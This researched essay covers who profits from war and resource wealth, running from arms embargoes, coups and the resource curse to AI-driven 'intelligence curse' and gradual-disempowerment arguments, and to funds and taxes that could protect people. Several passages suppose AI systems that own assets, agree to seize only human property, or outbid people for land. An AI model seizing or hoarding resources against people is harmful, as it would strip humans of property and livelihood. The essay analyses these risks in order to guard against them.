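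The blog post *Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not* (2008) quotes the economists' explanations. War kept new competitors out and made unofficial deals easier. The government and the rebels also needed money for weapons, so they undercut each other when selling mining rights. One former miner said foreign dealers paid the rebels $250 for the right to prospect.

The sample was only seven companies. Investors may also have feared the government that won the war more than they favored the war itself. Two years earlier, that government had suspended mining contracts and taken back large prospecting concessions. Even then, the companies would have been worth more while the government had an armed rival.

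**Arms embargoes.** DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, studied 153 arms makers and eight countries under United Nations arms embargoes at some point between 1990 and 2005. They picked 18 events during the embargoes that suddenly eased or worsened a conflict. When fighting gets worse, a company that breaks the embargo should gain, while one that obeys it should lose a little because it will have to wait longer to sell there legally.

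When fighting intensified in places under an arms embargo, arms makers based in countries with little corruption had abnormal stock returns of about −0.4% over three days, while those based in countries with a lot of corruption had abnormal returns of more than 1%. The pattern appeared in 13 of the 18 events, and there was no such difference when fighting intensified in places without an embargo. DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimated that illegal trade earned the typical company $1 million to $3 million a year.

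These are averages, so they can't show that any particular company broke an embargo. Investors might have been misinformed, and some of the companies may have sold to middlemen who then broke the embargo. Still, the results fit Baumol's theory well, because the same battle lowered the value of some arms makers and raised the value of others, depending on how risky it was to break the rules. The results also suggest that embargoes partly work. If every company had ignored them, none should have lost value when fighting got worse.

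**Coups.** *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) examines attempts by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its allies to overthrow the governments of Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile between 1952 and 1973. Four of those governments had taken over foreign companies' property, and investors in a Belgian mining company feared Congo's would too. The economists used declassified documents to date 22 secret decisions, such as a president's approval of a coup or its cancellation.

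In the four days after a coup was secretly approved, the shares of a company that had lost all its assets to the government would have risen 9.4% more than normal. The average company in the sample had lost, or stood to lose, about 18% of its value, which implies an extra rise of 1.6%. The effect disappeared when the economists moved the approval dates by 5 to 40 days in either direction. For the four coups that succeeded, about three quarters of the gains came before the coup, so someone was trading on secret information.

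Cuba was an exception. Share prices hardly reacted to approvals, perhaps because newspapers had already reported so much about the plans or because investors expected them to fail.

The study can't identify the traders or show whether profits influenced the governments' decisions. Ideology and the Cold War might have led to the same coups anyway. But there were opportunities for influence. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during the coup in Guatemala, had been on the board of United Fruit, which had lost land there. The telephone company ITT, which had a former CIA director on its board, offered the agency $1 million to overthrow Chile's president.

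United Fruit's share price also suggests that investors cared about whether the company would get its land back. Its shares fell during the coup, when the first junta to take power didn't support returning the land, and jumped when the CIA's candidate took over.

### What the Nye Committee found

Share prices show who stands to gain from a war, but not who helps to start it. The US Senate investigated the latter in 1934, when many Americans believed that arms makers and bankers had pushed the country into the First World War. Gerald Nye, a Republican senator from North Dakota, chaired a committee that held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 people, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and members of the du Pont family, whose company made explosives.

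The committee found that arms companies had bribed foreign officials, divided up foreign markets, and used one South American government's purchases to frighten its neighbours into buying too. It also found evidence that shipbuilders had colluded when bidding for navy contracts. It reported that its evidence didn't show that arms makers' activities alone had started wars, but it objected to leaving companies free to profit by frightening countries into arming.

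A narrow majority of the committee wanted the government to own arms factories, and the committee also proposed steep wartime taxes on profits. The Senate cut off the committee's funding in 1936 after Nye accused the late president Woodrow Wilson of having misled Congress about the war.

Historians have generally rejected the theory that arms makers dragged the United States into the war. John Wiltz argued in *In Search of Peace* (1963) that the committee's own evidence weakened that theory. Matthew Coulter, in *The Senate Munitions Inquiry of the 1930s* (1997), gave the committee more credit for exposing the close relationship between arms companies and the government departments that bought from them. On either reading, the most solid findings concern sales methods. These are still worrying, because a company that stokes fear between two neighbouring countries to sell them arms can make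 war more likely even if it doesn't want one.

### Most companies lose from war

Diamond miners and arms makers are unusual in that they can profit from war. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 60 countries over 150 years. When an average war is fought in a country, output there falls by close to 10%, consumer prices rise by about 20%, and returns on shares drop sharply. Neighbours and trading partners tend to suffer too. The owner of an ordinary portfolio of local companies should therefore want peace.

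*Proximity to War* (Federle, Müller and colleagues, 2022) found that in the four weeks around the start of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, share prices fell by more than 20% on average in 15 nearby European countries and by 6% in 51 others. Even within a country, companies closer to Ukraine lost more. Defence companies were the exception, and those near Ukraine did especially well.

Even arms makers can't count on a war to make them richer. According to SAFE Finance Blog's *What two conflicts reveal about investor expectations in the global arms industry* (2026), shares in the largest arms companies gained an average of 10 percentage points more than expected in the first week after the invasion of Ukraine, but showed no significant reaction to Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. The blog's explanation is that the invasion led European governments to promise much more military spending,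 including a 100-billion-euro German fund, whereas no major government changed its defence policy after the October attack. If so, arms makers profit mainly from promises to spend, which they can lobby for in peacetime.

The evidence on whole stock markets is more mixed. Guidolin and La Ferrara (2010), in *The Economic Effects of Violent Conflict*, studied how markets in the United States, Britain, France and Japan reacted to the start of 101 conflicts between 1974 and 2004. These markets reacted positively more often than negatively. The US market had a significant positive reaction to 12% of the conflicts, when chance alone would explain at most 5%. But most of the fighting was far away, so the result doesn't contradict the losses where wars take place, and it suggests that distant owners may have little to lose from wars.

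Companies may also fail to prevent a war that would hurt most of them. Suppose a war would cost each of 1,000 companies $1 million and earn one other company $100 million. Together, the losers would lose ten times what the winner gains. But none of them would spend more than $1 million to stop the war, and each would rather leave the effort to the others. The winner could spend $50 million lobbying for the war and still come out ahead.

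Publicity can make harm expensive even for a company that would otherwise gain from it. Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky (2022) gathered 20 years of data on murders of activists connected with mining projects. Companies lost value when news reports named them in connection with a murder. Raschky (2023), in *The Value of Names*, puts the median loss at $100 million and reports a larger loss when there was little other news to distract investors. Some of the damage came from lost supply contracts and the reactions of large investors. Murders were also more common where mines paid more in royalties to the government, which suggests that governments may also have something to gain.

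### Whether rich owners would defend property rights

According to the reassuring argument, rich owners, including AI systems that hold their own assets, have the most to lose from theft. If AI systems are much better than people at making money, they can get rich lawfully and have little need to rob anybody. They would also need courts to protect them from each other. Each would expect newer systems to overtake it one day, so it would want a rule that protects owners who have fallen behind. People under 80 have a similar reason not to support confiscating the savings of everyone over 80.

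The richer owners become compared with people, the less reason they have to risk disorder by robbing them. Suppose an owner with a fortune of 1,000 could spend 1 to seize people's land worth 20, gaining 19. The seizure would be a bad bet if it raised the chance that others would take the owner's whole fortune by more than about 2 percentage points. For an owner with a fortune of 1 million, an increase of about 0.002 percentage points would be enough.

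AI owners' interest in secure property protects people only if robbing people would also put other owners' property at risk. European empires often enforced settlers' title deeds in court while taking land from the people who already lived there, and the settlers didn't conclude that their own deeds were worthless. AI owners could likewise agree that only human property may be seized. A person of 50 has a reason to protect the property of 80-year-olds, because they expect to be 80 one day, but an AI system has no such reason to protect human property, since it will never be human. People would then need some other protection, such as AI owners who care about them or enough force of their own to deter seizure.

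The coups also give reason to be cautious about the argument. United Fruit and the other companies wanted their property back, and their shareholders gained when governments fell. So an owner can sincerely believe in property rights and still profit from violence, if a powerful state backs it and the law in question protects its own claims.

The argument also covers only some kinds of harm. An owner that never seizes anything may still sell weapons to people who do, or buy cheap licences from a government that needs money for a war. If rich owners fight each other, people nearby are in the same position as the villagers in the contest, even if no one wanted their land.

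### What to look for in a firm's accounts and lobbying

Harm is most likely to pay when several of the following conditions hold together.

| Condition | Sign in the accounts | Sign in the lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Victims can't make the firm pay | Almost nothing set aside for claims or insurance in a dangerous business | Campaigns for legal immunity |
| The person who orders doesn't pay or suffer | Most revenue comes from a few government contracts | Warnings about threats, timed to budget decisions |
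| Disorder keeps out competitors or weakens the government | Licence fees far below those in peaceful countries, with higher margins | Opposition to open auctions for mining rights |
| Breaking the rules is cheap | Large sales through middlemen in countries with weak controls | Opposition to public registers of arms exports |
| A state will use force for the firm | Seized or disputed assets make up much of its value | Former officials on its payroll, and requests for intervention |
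| The firm's own property is out of range | Sales in the war zone, but factories and staff elsewhere | Little interest in ceasefires that other local firms support |

None of these signs is proof. A company that makes air defences may get all its revenue from one government and warn about a threat that turns out to be real. A mine may pay low fees because the region is so dangerous that nobody else will work there. Comparing the firm with similar ones in peaceful places helps, as does checking how its share price moves when a ceasefire looks likely. But the air defence company's shares might fall then too, so what a firm does is often better evidence. A firm that also sells to the attacker, or pays officials to reject a settlement, is helping to create the danger it profits from.

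A firm without traded shares has no share price to show how investors react, and the same would probably be true of an AI system that held its own assets. An investigator would have to rely on the system's contracts, payments and contacts with officials. If the system made its own weapons and seized what it wanted directly, there might be no sale to record in any accounts.

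## Judging when control of resources removes the need for people

A militia that captures a gold mine can pay its fighters without taxing farmers or asking anyone for support, so it has less reason to care whether the farmers prosper. Oil states show how rulers behave when they don't need their people. People can also lose out when somebody who has nothing against them offers more for the land they live on. That depends mostly on who can pay more, and it can happen under a government that means well.

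### Rulers who can live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. Many researchers think this leads to bad government. They call the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly the "resource curse".

Suppose that educating a child costs a government $20,000 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $100,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $30,000. A government without oil needs that money, but a ruler with a large oil field can do without it, and may prefer to if educated people are more likely to demand elections. Oil doesn't change the $10,000 gain, however, so a greedy ruler who expected to stay in power for decades might still pay for the child's education.

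Resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly. Frankel, in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, compares 113 countries between 1970 and 2024 and estimates that growth was about 0.9% a year lower where fuels and minerals made up half of exports than in a country without resources. This is weak evidence of neglect, because there are other explanations for slower growth. Volatile commodity prices discourage investment, and a boom draws workers and money away from other export industries.

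The political evidence is more relevant. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence of three harmful effects, all from petroleum. It makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some types of corruption, and under certain conditions is associated with violent conflict breaking out in poor and middle-income countries.

### Whether oil keeps authoritarian governments in power

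Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the first of these effects in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies mostly compared countries with each other over a few decades. But a country may depend on oil and have a dictator for the same reason, such as a history that left it with few other industries and weak courts. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found no systematic tendency for them to become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources.

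Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s. Since about 1980, countries that produce less than $100 of oil per person a year have become democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produce more. With a threshold of $500, the difference is fivefold.

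Their explanation is that governments didn't receive most of the money until the 1970s, when a wave of nationalizations and new contracts gave it to them. Before that, a handful of Western companies owned the wells, ships and marketing networks in most oil-exporting countries and kept most of the profit. Very few countries also produced much oil in the early years. Only four were above the $100 threshold in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006, so little could be learned about oil from most of the two centuries of data.

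Andersen and Ross also found a mistake in how Haber and Menaldo had read the histories of 53 resource-reliant countries. Haber and Menaldo took the fact that most of these countries eventually became more democratic as evidence against a resource curse. But countries without oil moved further and faster toward democracy, so resource wealth may still have slowed the change.

The timing fits the theory well, since a ruler can't rely on money that goes to a foreign company, but it doesn't completely rule out other causes. Of the eleven countries that Andersen and Ross followed as steady producers from 1960, six are around the Persian Gulf, so part of the gap in that comparison may reflect the region's politics. Two others, Canada and the United States, had little room to become more democratic.

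### Norway, Congo and a better comparison

Resource wealth harms some countries but not others. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on how AI could affect ordinary people's bargaining power, contrasts Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo. Norway saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals in the ground, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

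Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an inquisitive press, when it discovered oil. Congo has had long periods of war and authoritarian rule. Congo's $24 trillion in minerals can't by itself explain how its rulers behave, because minerals that nobody has dug up provide no income. By Drago and Laine's figures, the two governments depend on resources to a similar degree, with oil providing about 30% of Norway's state revenue and mining about a third of Congo's.

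Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a fairer comparison, which the essays take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the early 1970s. Each then had a single ruling autocrat for decades, and each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, public services expanded quickly, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

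Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they have reason to fear a revolt. Oman's sultan was no more answerable to voters than Equatorial Guinea's president, but he needed to keep the population quiet. On this account, people who contribute nothing to a ruler's income can still do well if they can threaten his hold on power.

### When mineral prices rise, so does violence

Resources can also free armed groups from needing popular support. In *This mine is mine!*, Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017) studied this by dividing Africa into more than 10,000 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator. For every year from 1997 to 2010, they recorded whether each square had an active mine and whether any violent event, from riots to battles, took place there.

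Squares with mines had more violence, but that could be because mines tend to be in remote places with weak policing. Fighting can also close mines, which would hide some of the effect. The economists therefore used changes in world mineral prices, which fighting in one African district is unlikely to affect. Suppose gold doubles in price while copper stays the same. If violence then rises in a country's gold areas but not in its copper areas or in places without mines, the price of gold is the likely cause. This comparison removes the effects of anything that touches the whole country in a given year, such as an election, and of anything permanent about a place, such as its terrain. Their main test included only squares where mining never started or stopped.

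A large rise in mineral prices (one standard deviation) increased the yearly chance of violence in a mining area from 16.9% to 22.5%. Berman and colleagues estimate that the steep rise in mineral prices over the period, largely due to demand from China and India, accounted for 14% to 24% of the average level of violence across African countries.

Some of the extra violence may have been protests over pollution or fights over more valuable mines. But the study also tracked rebel groups after they won or lost battles. A group that captured a mining area then fought about three times as much, including in other parts of the country, which suggests that money from the mine paid for further fighting. Companies sometimes fund rebels too. Human Rights Watch accused the mining company AngloGold Ashanti of giving money and transport to a rebel group that controlled a gold district in eastern Congo.

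Prices had less effect on violence in countries with less corruption, but whether a country was democratic made little difference. So the democratic institutions that helped Norway share its oil income may do less to stop people from fighting over a mine. The data mostly cover large mines and leave out many small and illegal ones.

A rebel group that controls a mine still needs people to dig and fight. The diamond companies that Guidolin and La Ferrara studied needed miners, and the soldiers in any army can desert. Nobody has observed a ruler or militia that could do without both workers and soldiers.

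### From oil income to AI income

Drago and Laine argue that AI could create such rulers. They define the intelligence curse as powerful organizations losing their incentive to invest in people once AI can do people's work. In their view, governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organizations' power. Automation would remove most of that income. Governments would then live on taxes from AI companies and other large firms, and those firms would sell mainly to each other and to governments.

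Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest that a shift towards the revenue patterns of Norway, Saudi Arabia and Congo would be a sign that the curse was taking hold. But Norway doesn't neglect its people, so such a shift would show only that a government had become able to neglect them. The amount it spends on schools and clinics would be better evidence of whether it was doing so.

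AI's version of the resource curse could be worse than the original, because AI could make schools a bad investment. In the school example, if machines did nearly all work, the same education might raise a child's lifetime earnings by only $10,000, and the government would get back $3,000 of the $20,000 it spent. It would lose money on each child, whereas schools are still a good investment for an oil ruler who neglects them. Parents might still want human teachers, as Drago and Laine acknowledge, but that wouldn't fund the schools. Oil also runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving.

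The essays use an example from the ancient world to support the broader claim that technology shapes who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite, who dominated the battlefield, could afford bronze weapons and chariots. Once smiths could work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population. Power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. If this pattern holds, cheap and effective military drones would shift power back towards whoever owned them.

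Drones matter because the threat of revolt seems to have helped people in Oman. Drago and Laine expect that threat to weaken as AI helps governments spot opposition early and put it down without soldiers. They also point out that a ruler who buys off the public out of fear could stop once the fear passes.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a similar end to the dependence between classes. Carvalho argues that the twentieth-century welfare state was largely a way to prevent socialist revolution. If elites could get production, innovation and military strength from machines, they might undo public education and would have no selfish reason to support a universal basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, while Drago and Laine expect it unless people act to prevent it.

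David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks idle citizens might frighten democratic governments too. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that states can tolerate protest partly because most people have to be at work. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing to do but campaign for larger payments, governments might restrict protest to keep functioning. They would also lose one reason to allow free movement, because people would no longer need to get to work.

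### Where the comparison with oil is weak

In a LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one critic didn't believe the usual story of the resource curse and thought Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to support it. The reply cited historical cases in which resource income changed how a state treated its people. In the nineteenth century, Peru's government sold guano, bird droppings used as fertilizer. It abolished other taxes, borrowed heavily, and could exist with hardly any contact with the society it governed. By 1900, nitrates and iodine provided half of Chile's state revenue.

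Peru and Chile fit Andersen and Ross's explanation, because their governments received resource income long before most oil states did. But they also complicate it, because one of the taxes that guano income let Peru abolish had fallen hardest on the poor. People may be glad to escape a tax even if they lose influence along with it.

Another difference between AI companies and oil states is that oil in the ground stays valuable while its owner does nothing, whereas an AI model loses much of its value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. A company that has to spend everything it earns on the next model doesn't have an oil state's easy income. Competition helps customers while it lasts, but it doesn't restore anyone's job. It may even make companies less willing to pay for public services, since taxes would leave them less to spend on the next model.

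Another critic in the same discussion thought that economic irrelevance works too slowly to be the main danger, and that AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying would come sooner. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier as people's economic role shrinks, but propaganda is a separate threat that the essays address only in passing. That seems right about coups, since a general strike can stop a coup only if the country needs the strikers. But it suggests that economic irrelevance weakens people's defences against an attack, and the attack itself might need a different response.

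The argument also leaves out ordinary decency. Governments support many people who pay no taxes and could never threaten anyone, including severely disabled children, and voters generally want them to. As the economy grows, the same support would take a smaller share of output. Paying $20,000 a year to each of 100 million people costs $2 trillion, which is 20% of a $10 trillion economy. If the economy grew tenfold, the payments would take only 2%, which even an elite that is only slightly generous might be willing to pay.

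This reassurance depends on what $20,000 will buy. If the growth makes land and energy much more expensive, a payment that a family can live on comfortably today might not be enough to feed them.

### How people can be outbid while they get richer

Suppose people have a total income of 900 and spend 20% of it on land, while a non-human owner has an income of 100 and spends all of it on land for server farms. People spend 180 and the owner spends 100, so people get 180/280, or 64%, of the land. Some decades later, people and the owner each have an income of 2,000. People now spend 400 on land and the owner 2,000, so people get 400/2,400, or 17%.

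People's income has more than doubled, but they have about a quarter as much land as before. To keep their original 64% of the land, they would have to spend 3,600, which is 1.8 times their income. Even if they spent their entire income of 2,000 on land, they would get just over half of that.

This goes beyond the rule that markets weight buyers' wants by wealth, because people and the owner are equally rich in the later period. People have little land because they also want food, clothes and medical care, while the owner wants only land. A buyer that wants only one thing can dominate the market for it long before it dominates the economy.

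Whether this would be a disaster depends on what people use land for. If they need it to grow food, harvests per hectare would have to rise almost fourfold to make up for the loss. If they need it for housing, they could build taller, though they might miss having gardens. The example also assumes that people keep spending 20% of their income on land. They would probably spend a larger share as land became scarce and give up other things.

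Who owns the land at the start strongly affects who gets to use it. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with a product that machines can make ever more cheaply and another good, such as land, in fixed supply. Once spending on the cheap product has settled, each group's share of the land is a weighted average of its share of other purchasing power and its share of land ownership. With equal weights, people with half of the other purchasing power would use 70% of the land if they owned 90% of it, but only 25% if they owned none. Owners receive the higher rents, so a rise in land prices hurts them much less than it hurts tenants.

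For the same reason, dividing land more equally doesn't always make access to it more equal. If poor families own most of the land and rich families have most of the other income, the two inequalities partly cancel out. In one of Song's simulations they cancel completely, and dividing the land equally makes access less equal.

### Cheap goods don't always make land dearer

It is tempting to conclude that automation must drive up land prices, because people who spend less on cheap machine-made goods have more left to bid for land. Song shows that this depends on how much more of those goods they buy. In the model, total land rent is

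R = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

Here M is the economy's supply of a basic resource, which people can consume directly or use to make the automated product. The product's price is q and the amount made is X, so making it uses qX of the resource. The ratio β/γ is how much people spend on land for each unit of the resource they consume directly.

Suppose M is 100 and β/γ is 1. If automated goods use 40 units of the resource, land rent is 60. Now suppose better machines lower the price of each item. If people buy the same goods as before, the goods use only 10 units and rent rises to 90. If people respond by buying so much more that the goods use 70 units, rent falls to 30.

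So a drop in the price of software or robots is a poor guide to future rents, and total spending on them is a better one. Land should become more expensive in a country where people quickly have all the automated goods they want, but it may not if they keep wanting more. The model leaves out buyers like the server-farm owner, whose demand for land would raise rents in either case.

### What a higher electricity bill can show

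Data centres already compete with households for electricity, memory chips, water and land. A rise in the price of any of these could be an early sign that people are being outbid, but only if data centres caused it.

General inflation figures can't settle that. US inflation in the second quarter of 2026 was higher with food and energy included than without them, so food and energy prices must have risen faster than most others. But energy includes petrol as well as electricity, and a drought or a rise in gas prices would raise the figures just as a surge in demand from data centres would.

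A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Its power lines and other fixed costs come to $500 million a year, or 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and it buys power for another 6 cents. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $1,100. Then a data centre connects and uses another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

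If the grid has spare capacity, the utility spreads the same fixed costs over more sales, and the household's bill falls to about $1,017. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on lines and the extra demand raises the price of power to 7 cents, the bill rises to about $1,283.

Now suppose that higher gas prices would have added 1 cent per kilowatt-hour even without the data centre. The household's bill is then about $1,383, which is $283 more than before. Without the data centre it would have been $1,200, so the data centre accounts for $183 of the increase and gas for $100. Attributing the whole increase to the data centre would overstate its effect by $100. Any estimate of how much data centres raised bills in 2025 and 2026 depends on a similar guess about what would have happened without them, and the effect should differ from one grid to another. Regulators can also reduce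 the effect on household bills by making data centres pay for the lines they need.

Even a careful estimate wouldn't isolate AI, because data centres also store photographs and run banks' websites. If AI used half of the new data centre's electricity, it would be reasonable to attribute about half of the $183 to AI.

Memory chips reach households mostly inside other products. If a $600 phone contains $40 of memory and the price of memory doubles, the phone might cost about 7% more. Chip makers can switch some production from phone memory to server memory, so demand for AI can raise the price of a phone that runs no AI. But memory prices also rise when manufacturers cut production after a glut. To separate the two causes, we would need to know both how much memory factories made and who bought it. If output fell, part of the price rise would have happened without any new demand.

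Competition for **water and land** is more local. A data centre that evaporates water for cooling could compete with farmers in a dry valley but make no difference beside a large river, so a national total would be of little use. If a public utility sets household water charges, they may stay the same during a shortage, and falling water tables or limits on farmers' use would be better evidence than the price. Land with a strong electricity connection can become very expensive without affecting the price of a wheat field fifty kilometres away.

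The companies that buy so much electricity and hardware for data centres today belong to people, and many of their customers are people too. If their demand raises a family's electricity bill, a richer buyer has made a necessity more expensive for others. That isn't evidence that a non-human owner is taking resources away from humanity, because the profits and much of what the data centres produce still go to people, though often not to the family with the higher bill.

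### Which resources can grow

The land example is bleak because nobody can make more land. If the two buyers bid for something else, the result would depend on how easily producers could expand supply. With the same amounts of money, people would end up with the following.

| How supply responds | Change in price | Change in the amount people get |
|---|---|---|
| It is fixed | 8.6 times higher | −74% |
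| It doubles when the price doubles | 2.9 times higher | −24% |
| It expands at constant cost | None | +122% |

Memory chips are closest to the last row over years, because high prices encourage companies to build more factories. Electricity is in between. Companies can build more power stations, but they need sites, fuel and transmission lines, and neighbours often object. Cities can recycle water or remove salt from seawater, which uses more electricity. The supply of land in a particular place is the closest to fixed, though people can use it more intensively.

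A shortage that looks alarming in 2026 can therefore be over by 2032. The most important prices for the long run are those that stay high after producers have had time to respond.

Even a fixed stock doesn't always become more valuable. Song compares two ways computing hardware could be scarce. If the number of chips is fixed but better software gets more work out of each one, and people want only a certain amount of that work, the income from owning chips falls almost to zero. But if something such as the power supply puts a hard limit on the work itself, chip owners keep earning income. So who profits from scarcity depends on which limits better technology can't get around.

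In Wiblin's interview, Duvenaud expected a long and mostly pleasant period before such limits mattered, in which goods and services became cheaper and better while the machine economy kept doubling. But repeated doubling uses up a resource quickly. If machines used 1% of some resource and their use doubled every two years, it would reach half of the resource in about eleven years and all of it two years later. For most of that time, warnings about running out would seem exaggerated.

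Kulveit and colleagues add that machines may use scarce resources more efficiently than people do, which would create pressure to move land and energy away from human uses. Duvenaud worries that the government might not let people who own their land outright keep refusing offers for it. It could come to see a family living on an acre as wasteful, when the same land and sunlight could run millions of digital minds that it considered more deserving. It could then tax the land based on what the highest bidder would pay, and a family whose income hadn't kept up would have to sell. Citizens could probably stop such a tax in a country that needed their work or votes.

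## Choosing a safeguard that fits the failure

Most safeguards fix one kind of failure, so the choice depends on what has gone wrong. A yearly dividend might save the home of a family that would otherwise have to sell its land because its income hasn't kept up. It would do little for villagers under shellfire, or for shareholders whose company ignores them.

### Public funds that own capital for everyone

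If wages fall, a public fund that owns shares and bonds on people's behalf can still provide them with an income. Alaska and Norway both built such funds from oil money. Alaska pays some of the returns to residents in cash, while Norway uses them to help pay for government services.

Alaska's fund held $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). That is about $150,000 for each person who receives the yearly dividend, but the dividend is small. KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) reports that over 600,000 Alaskans receive it, and that the 2025 payment of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation. In 2026 they were due another $1,000, plus $200 in energy relief, according to El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026).

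Most of what the fund pays out goes to the state government. Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) puts the fund's contribution at more than 66% of the state's annual revenue. Legislators therefore have to choose between larger dividends and better services. In April 2026, a House committee proposed a dividend of about $3,800, which would have used nearly half of the state's $3 billion rainy-day fund. KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) quotes a senator who would rather repair schools that are "literally falling apart". It also reports that economists think cutting the dividend hurts poor residents most. A $2,000 cut is 10% of a $20,000 income but 1% of a $200,000 income.

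Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but lets legislators decide how to use the earnings. After fifty years, the principal is still there, but the dividend has shrunk. Inflation can also slowly reduce the principal's value. Offsetting it in the 2026 fiscal year would have taken an estimated $1.5 billion, but legislators didn't approve the transfer, so the money stayed in an account they are free to spend. This gradual loss is easy to miss in a year when the fund earns 12%.

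Norway's fund is much larger, at around $2.3 trillion, and its stakes are equivalent to about 1.5% of all listed companies worldwide, according to Hindustan Times' *World's largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3* (2026). IPE, a pensions magazine, quotes a Norwegian finance minister on the rule that limits spending to 3% of the fund a year over the long term. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) set 2026 spending at 2.7%. Its *Fiscal policy in 2026* gives the original proposal for spending as 579.4 billion kroner, which would cover 26.8% of government expenditure.

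That proposal was 58% higher than spending in 2023, yet it obeyed the rule because the fund had grown so quickly. According to the IMF's *Enhancing Norway's Fiscal Framework* (2025), the fund grew in one year from about 400% to about 490% of the mainland economy, which excludes oil and gas. But prices can also fall. If the fund lost half its value, the same spending would go from 2.7% of the fund to 5.4%, and the government would have to break the rule or find the money elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2026, investment losses and a stronger krone took 750 billion kroner, more than a year's spending, off the fund's value, by the figures in Interfax's *Суверенный фонд Норвегии в III квартале получил отрицательную доходность* (2026).

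A country without oil could acquire capital by taxing companies in shares instead of cash. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to do this to companies that develop generative AI. Suppose large companies worth $50 trillion gave up a tenth of their shares, and the shares earned 5% a year. Each of 300 million people would get about $830 a year, which is too little to replace a wage. The payment would rise to about $8,300 if AI made the companies ten times as valuable, which is also when people would need it most.

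*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* favours a similar scheme, universal basic capital, in which everyone holds an equal right to some capital income. People must not be able to sell this right, or those short of money would sell to the rich and the old inequality would return. Companies might also move abroad to escape the scheme, so one proposal is to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, wherever it is headquartered.

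Because such a fund spends some of its money, it would fall behind an owner that earned the same return and reinvested all of it. If Norway's fund spent 2.7% of its value a year, its size relative to that owner would halve about every 25 years, but its annual payouts could still grow as long as its return stayed above 2.7%.

### What a government can tax when wages disappear

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend different taxes depending on whether people still do most of the consuming or AI systems absorb much of the output themselves.

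Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax consumption while people do most of the consuming. Suppose an owner has $100 and the government takes a third of all spending. If the owner spends the money now, it buys $67 worth of goods. If the owner invests it for a year at 5% and then spends it, it buys $70 worth, so waiting still earns 5%. If the government took a third of the investment return instead, waiting would earn only 3.3%, and owners would have less reason to build factories. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. If the government shares the revenue equally, people who spend little get back more than they pay.

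They would also tax land, radio spectrum and satellite orbits more heavily, since taxing these doesn't reduce their supply. Such a tax needn't drive a family off its land. Suppose land rents total $60 billion in a country of 10 million people, and the government takes half and divides it equally among them. A family of four receives $12,000. If its own land would rent for $20,000, it owes $10,000 and gains $2,000 overall, even if richer bidders have driven rents up.

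Many proposals would tax AI directly, for instance by charging for each token a model produces. Korinek and Lockwood would tax households' use of chatbots but exempt a hospital that uses AI to read scans, because taxing the hospital would make treatment more expensive. *Redistributive Policies* warns that a tax on AI software would eventually bring in little. Once software is plentiful, most of the income goes to the owners of chips and robots, which remain scarce. If the price of an AI's answer falls by 99% and people ask ten times as many questions, spending on answers falls by 90%, and so does the tax revenue. A tax on AI might still be useful earlier. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that it becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

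A consumption tax raises nothing from an owner that never consumes. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood model an AI system that owns all the capital and spends some of the output on its own goals. The government can't tax that spending, but each year it takes a fixed fraction of the rest and gives it to people. Korinek and Lockwood compare choosing this fraction to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree. In the simplest version, the best fraction equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually about 4% a year.

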